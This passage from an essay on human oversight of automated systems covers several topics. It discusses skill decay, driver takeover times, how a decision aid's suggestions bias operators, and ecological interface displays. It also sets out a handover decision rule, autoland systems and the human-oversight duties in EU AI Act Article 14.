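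Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a trial in which nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students practised mathematics, some with GPT-4 and a control group without it. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group in practice, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without the chatbot. Students whose version gave hints but not answers did even better in practice, and the harm to exam results largely disappeared.

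Both trials measured learning over hours or weeks, not what happens to an operator over ten years. But they show that the harm to learning depends on how people use a machine. People learn little by watching a machine do the work, but the same machine can also be used in ways that require effort from them.

### Practising for surprises

Bainbridge suggests that operators maintain their skills by running the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. If that is impractical, she says, they need a simulator. A crude one is enough to teach how the process generally behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. The most successful automated systems, in which people seldom have to intervene, may therefore need the most spending on training, even if a company bought the system to save on labour.

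What people practise matters as well as how much. The pilots who coped badly with a stall they weren't expecting had all practised stalls. In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues tested a remedy by training two groups of pilots to handle control problems in a simulator. One group met the problems in a predictable order, while the other got varied problems without knowing what was coming. When a later problem surprised both groups, the second group was better at applying what it had learned.

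This is encouraging, but the study was small, and the surprise it tested was still a control problem in an aeroplane. Variable training mainly gives people practice at noticing that their first explanation is wrong and looking for another. That should also help with unforeseen events, but nobody has shown how much.

### How long a driver needs

Even a skilled person may not be ready in time. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. On average, drivers first braked, steered or pressed a button 2.72 seconds after the request or the event that required them to take over. The averages for individual test conditions ranged from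 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Much of this variation has known causes. The table shows how the average changed when researchers varied one thing and kept the rest of the experiment the same.

| Change | Effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver is holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Driver is doing a visual task, hands free | +0.29 seconds |
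| Driver has already taken over once | −1.00 second |
| Warning is a sound or vibration, not only a light | −1.41 seconds |

(The figures for closed eyes and for the type of warning come from five or fewer experiments each.)

Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had more time available. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took about 20 seconds. A driver who takes over slowly may therefore have been able to do it faster, and Zhang and colleagues call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over quickly from their motivation to do so.

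The average can also mislead a designer because a few drivers take far longer than most, and conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread. Suppose half of all drivers respond within 3 seconds, and the times follow a log-normal curve with $\sigma = 0.5$, which has a long tail on the slow side. Then 28% of drivers need more than 4 seconds, and between 4% and 5% need more than 7. A car that allows only a little more than the average time will regularly hand over to a driver who isn't ready.

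Some cars have given drivers almost no time to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two real vehicles in situations that exceeded their steering systems' limits. One issued a takeover request 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A car can also fail silently, with no request at all, which is the most worrying case in unforeseen conditions. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a review of the field, lists silent failures among the factors that significantly affect takeover time.

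A takeover also continues after the driver touches the brake. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. Nearly all the experiments used simulators and simple hazards, such as a stationary car in the lane. A driver can respond to that by braking, without first working out what is going on.

### Fallbacks that buy time

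An earlier warning helps, but only up to a point. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and concluded that no fixed warning time can suit all drivers and situations. Drivers overreact if the warning comes too late, and if it comes much too early they may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The review proposes that the car predict how long the individual driver will need, perhaps by detecting a phone in her hand, and add a buffer. That is sensible for a motorway exit, which the car can anticipate a minute ahead, but an unforeseen event may leave it with no basis for a prediction.

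The alternative is for the machine to keep things safe while the person gets ready. A car can slow down and hold its lane after issuing a takeover request. Bainbridge proposes that operators gain time in a similar way, by practising a few stabilising actions until they can do them without thinking. If a person doesn't have time for all of these actions, the machine should carry out some of them. The Qantas pilots had the autopilot hold the aircraft steady while they spent 50 minutes dealing with their alerts, which fits her observation that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers.

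### A suggestion that spoils the check

A person with plenty of skill and time can still fail as a backup because the machine has influenced their judgement. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, examined this with an airline route-planning program. They describe keeping a person "in the loop" as the usual safeguard for a decision aid whose designers could not anticipate every scenario. The person is supposed to recognise a bad recommendation and override it.

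Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested three versions of a flight-planning program on 30 airline pilots. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, a follow-up report, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. Participants had to reroute aircraft around problems such as bad weather. In the simplest version, they sketched a route on a map and the computer calculated its consequences, such as fuel use. In another, they could also set requirements and have the computer find a route that met them. The most automated version proposed a route by itself.

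When the computer proposed a route before people had thought the problem through, the proposal affected how they assessed the situation and compared the alternatives. Suppose the program treats a storm forecast as certain and recommends a fuel-saving route that passes close to the storm. Someone who starts with a blank map will probably ask how reliable the forecast is, but someone who starts with the computer's route may only check it against the forecast and find nothing wrong.

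People may miss more bad plans when they see an aid's recommendation than when they judge alone, so a common calculation can underestimate how many bad plans will be approved. Suppose an aid is wrong in 10% of cases and a person judging alone misses 20% of bad plans. Multiplying these rates suggests that 2% of plans will be both bad and approved. If seeing the recommendation makes the person miss 60% of the bad plans, the figure is 6%. The effect is most harmful in unforeseen conditions, where the aid is most likely to be wrong.

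One remedy is to reverse the order, so that the person makes a plan and the machine checks it. Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues tested this in 1999 with laboratory staff who identify antibodies in blood before a transfusion. The staff worked through each case themselves, and the program alerted them when they skipped a step or drew a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. On cases that the program's knowledge covered well, they made fewer errors than a group without the alerts, and they did no worse on a case that it didn't cover.

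A critic keeps people in practice because they still do the work, and its mistakes are easier to resist because the person has already formed an opinion. The Turkish chatbot that gave hints worked similarly. Using a critic takes longer, because a person has to produce a complete plan before the machine can give useful feedback. It therefore suits a dispatcher with ten minutes better than a driver with four seconds. It also loses most of the labour savings the company hoped for.

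### Displays that show what must hold

People who take over also need to see what has gone wrong, even if it is not on any list of faults. Ecological interface design, the approach of Vicente and Rasmussen, displays the relations that must hold whenever the plant is working properly. Its designers describe the plant at five levels, here applied to a tank that feeds water to a boiler:

1. Purpose: keep the boiler supplied with water.
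2. Abstract function: the flows of mass and energy. Water that comes in either goes out or raises the level.
3. Generalised function: pumping, storing and heating.
4. Physical function: what each component can do, such as the maximum flow through a pump.
5. Physical form: where the components are and what they look like.

Each level contains the purpose of the level below it, and the level below contains the means of achieving that purpose. An operator can therefore start at the top and search downwards. Suppose the display shows inflow and outflow as two bars, joined at their ends by a line whose slope indicates how fast the fluid level should be changing. If the line is flat but the fluid level is falling, the operator can see that mass is unaccounted for, whatever the cause. She can then check the lower levels to find out whether there is a leak or a faulty gauge.

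Vicente and Rasmussen distinguish slips, in which someone means to do the right thing but does it wrongly, from mistakes, in which the intention itself is wrong. Clear labels and well-placed knobs reduce slips. In unforeseen events the main danger is mistakes, because the operator has misunderstood the plant, so the display has to help the operator reason about it. They also want the display to keep routine work easy, so that operators don't have to reason about mass balances when a glance and habit are enough.

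Licensed operators tested the ecological displays in a full simulator of a boiling-water reactor at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Nathan Lau, Greg Jamieson and colleagues reported in 2008 that the displays had a marked advantage over conventional ones when operators were monitoring the plant during events nobody had anticipated. They found little benefit in anticipated events, for which the operators had procedures. The theory predicts this pattern, and the study is the best direct evidence for any of the remedies here because it tested professional operators on unanticipated events. But few crews took part, and the displays covered only the turbine side of the plant.

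Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson found in 2004 that an ecological display could make failures harder to diagnose in a plant with few sensors. A display of mass balance depends on accurate flow meters, and if the computer calculates a missing value, the display can look consistent when the plant is not. In 2015, Clark Borst, John Flach and Joost Ellerbroek, who defend such displays, discussed another concern, that showing people exactly where the limits are may encourage them to work closer to those limits.

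Bainbridge raised another doubt nine years before Vicente and Rasmussen published their paper. People remember information better if they have had to think about its meaning, so a display that makes everything obvious may teach the operator less about the plant and leave her worse off if the display fails.

Ecological displays also depend on relations that engineers know and can measure, such as conservation of mass, which holds in every tank. Remote workers have no comparable relation for working out what a police officer in the road is trying to do, so these displays are likely to help much more in a power station than in a robotaxi control room.

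### When to hand over

These findings bear on a decision that a machine's designers have to make in advance: when it meets something it may not be able to handle, should it hand over to a person or try by itself? Let $t$ be the chance that the person is ready in time and $h$ the chance that a ready person succeeds. If an unready person always fails, a handover fails with probability $1 - th$. Let $m$ be the machine's own chance of success, and let $L_h$ and $L_m$ be the losses if the person or the machine fails. The machine should hand over when

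$$(1 - th)\,L_h < (1 - m)\,L_m.$$

Suppose the person is ready in time in 60% of cases and succeeds in 80% of those, while the machine succeeds in 60% of all cases. In the table, $L_h$ is 1.

| $t$ | $L_m$ | Expected loss, person | Expected loss, machine | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.40 | Machine |
| 0.6 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.80 | Person |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | Person |

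In the first row, the machine should act even though a ready person is better at the task, because the person is so often late. In the second row, a failed machine attempt causes twice the loss, perhaps because the machine would carry on at full speed, whereas a late driver would find the car slowing down. In the third row, the losses are equal again, but the person is ready 90% of the time.

Under the rule, if losses are equal, the system should hand over whenever $th$ exceeds $m$, which here means $t$ must be above 0.75. The drivers in the log-normal example would need about 4.2 seconds of warning to reach that level. The product $th$ also shows where to spend money. Starting from the first row, ten more percentage points of readiness add 8 points to the person's overall chance of success, while ten more points of skill add only 6, and better training adds little if the operator usually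 arrives too late.

The rule treats the choice as final, but sometimes the machine can wait for the person and try by itself only if nobody responds. The chance of failure is then

$$(1-t)(1-m) + t(1-h) = 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.28,$$

which is better than 0.40 for the machine and 0.52 for the person. This advantage depends on the machine's chances surviving the wait. If waiting cuts them from 0.6 to 0.3, the combined chance of failure rises to 0.40, and the machine might as well have acted at once.

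The rule can also mislead a company that applies it one case at a time. Say $t$ is 0.9 and the person handles the difficult cases, since $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ is more than 0.6. The machine does everything else, and over the years lack of practice reduces $h$ to 0.65. Now $th$ is 0.585, so under the rule the machine takes the difficult cases as well. The person practises even less, and $h$ falls further. Each decision is correct by the rule, yet the company ends up with nobody who can take over when the machine can't handle a case. To prevent this, the company would have to count practice as part of the benefit of a handover, or provide it separately.

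In an unforeseen condition, nobody knows $m$ or $h$, and a machine's estimate of $m$ may be far too high. The agent that searched the UTF-16 logs would have estimated a high $m$. Designers can estimate $t$ much better, because it depends less on the event than on whether the person is awake, trained and looking at the right screen, and on how many other machines need help at that moment. The rule also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as success. If only a person can say what is acceptable, a high $m$ doesn't settle who should decide.

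### One pilot asleep, or none awake

Manufacturers have proposed letting airliners cruise with one pilot at the controls while the other sleeps. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this extended minimum-crew operations and commissioned a study of it from a group led by the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR. The study concluded in 2025 that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as flying with two pilots on duty. It cited the risk of a lone pilot falling ill or dozing off, the loss of cross-checking between two people, and sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking.

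Most of these concerns are about $t$ in the rule. If one of two pilots on duty collapses, the other is ready almost immediately. A sleeping pilot has to wake up, overcome grogginess, reach the seat and work out what is happening. The captain of Air France 447 got back from his rest only after the aircraft had stalled. In ordinary cruise the autopilot can hold the aircraft steady while the other pilot wakes up, so the arrangement would nearly always work. But when the speed readings failed over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the reserve pilot would be needed most urgently in that kind of event. The study put the burden of proof on those who want the change, which is reasonable given the present arrangement's good record, but it did not prove that flying with one pilot on duty is dangerous.

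Garmin's emergency autoland system instead makes the automation a backup for the pilot. It is for small aircraft, often flown by a single pilot, and the US regulator first approved it in 2020. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, announces the emergency by radio, lands the plane and stops the engine.

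If the pilot is unconscious, $t$ is zero and a human attempt is certain to fail. If a failed attempt by the machine would cause the same losses, the machine should act whenever it has any chance of success. It only has to do better than no pilot at all, which is a far easier standard than a driverless taxi has to meet. It also doesn't have to identify why the pilot has stopped responding. A reserve machine's attention and ability to land don't fade during years without an emergency, though its owner still has to maintain it.

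The system can wrongly treat a pilot as incapacitated, however. It first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, after a King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure on a flight from Aspen, Colorado. It started automatically and reported to controllers that the pilot was incapacitated. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots were wearing oxygen masks and fully conscious. They decided to leave the system in control while they monitored it, and the aircraft landed safely near Denver. The mistake did no harm because the pilots could have taken over at any moment.

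The system is only a partial answer to unforeseen conditions, because its designers planned for a disabled pilot in an aircraft that still works. It is probably of little use if the controls fail, as they did on United 232.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or that help run critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

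- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

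These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Cars and aircraft are largely exempt from Article 14. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules for those industries.

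The list covers most of the weaknesses that Bainbridge and Smith's team described, and its mention of automation bias is unusually specific for a law. But being aware of a bias may not protect anyone from it. The flight planners were professionals with good reason to distrust a bad route, and seeing the computer's proposal early still affected their judgement. Showing the proposal later, or having the machine criticise the person's own plan, would address the cause, but Article 14 doesn't require either. It also doesn't specify how quickly the overseer must be able to respond or how often they must succeed, so a company could install a stop button and train its staff to use it without measuring $t$ or $h$.
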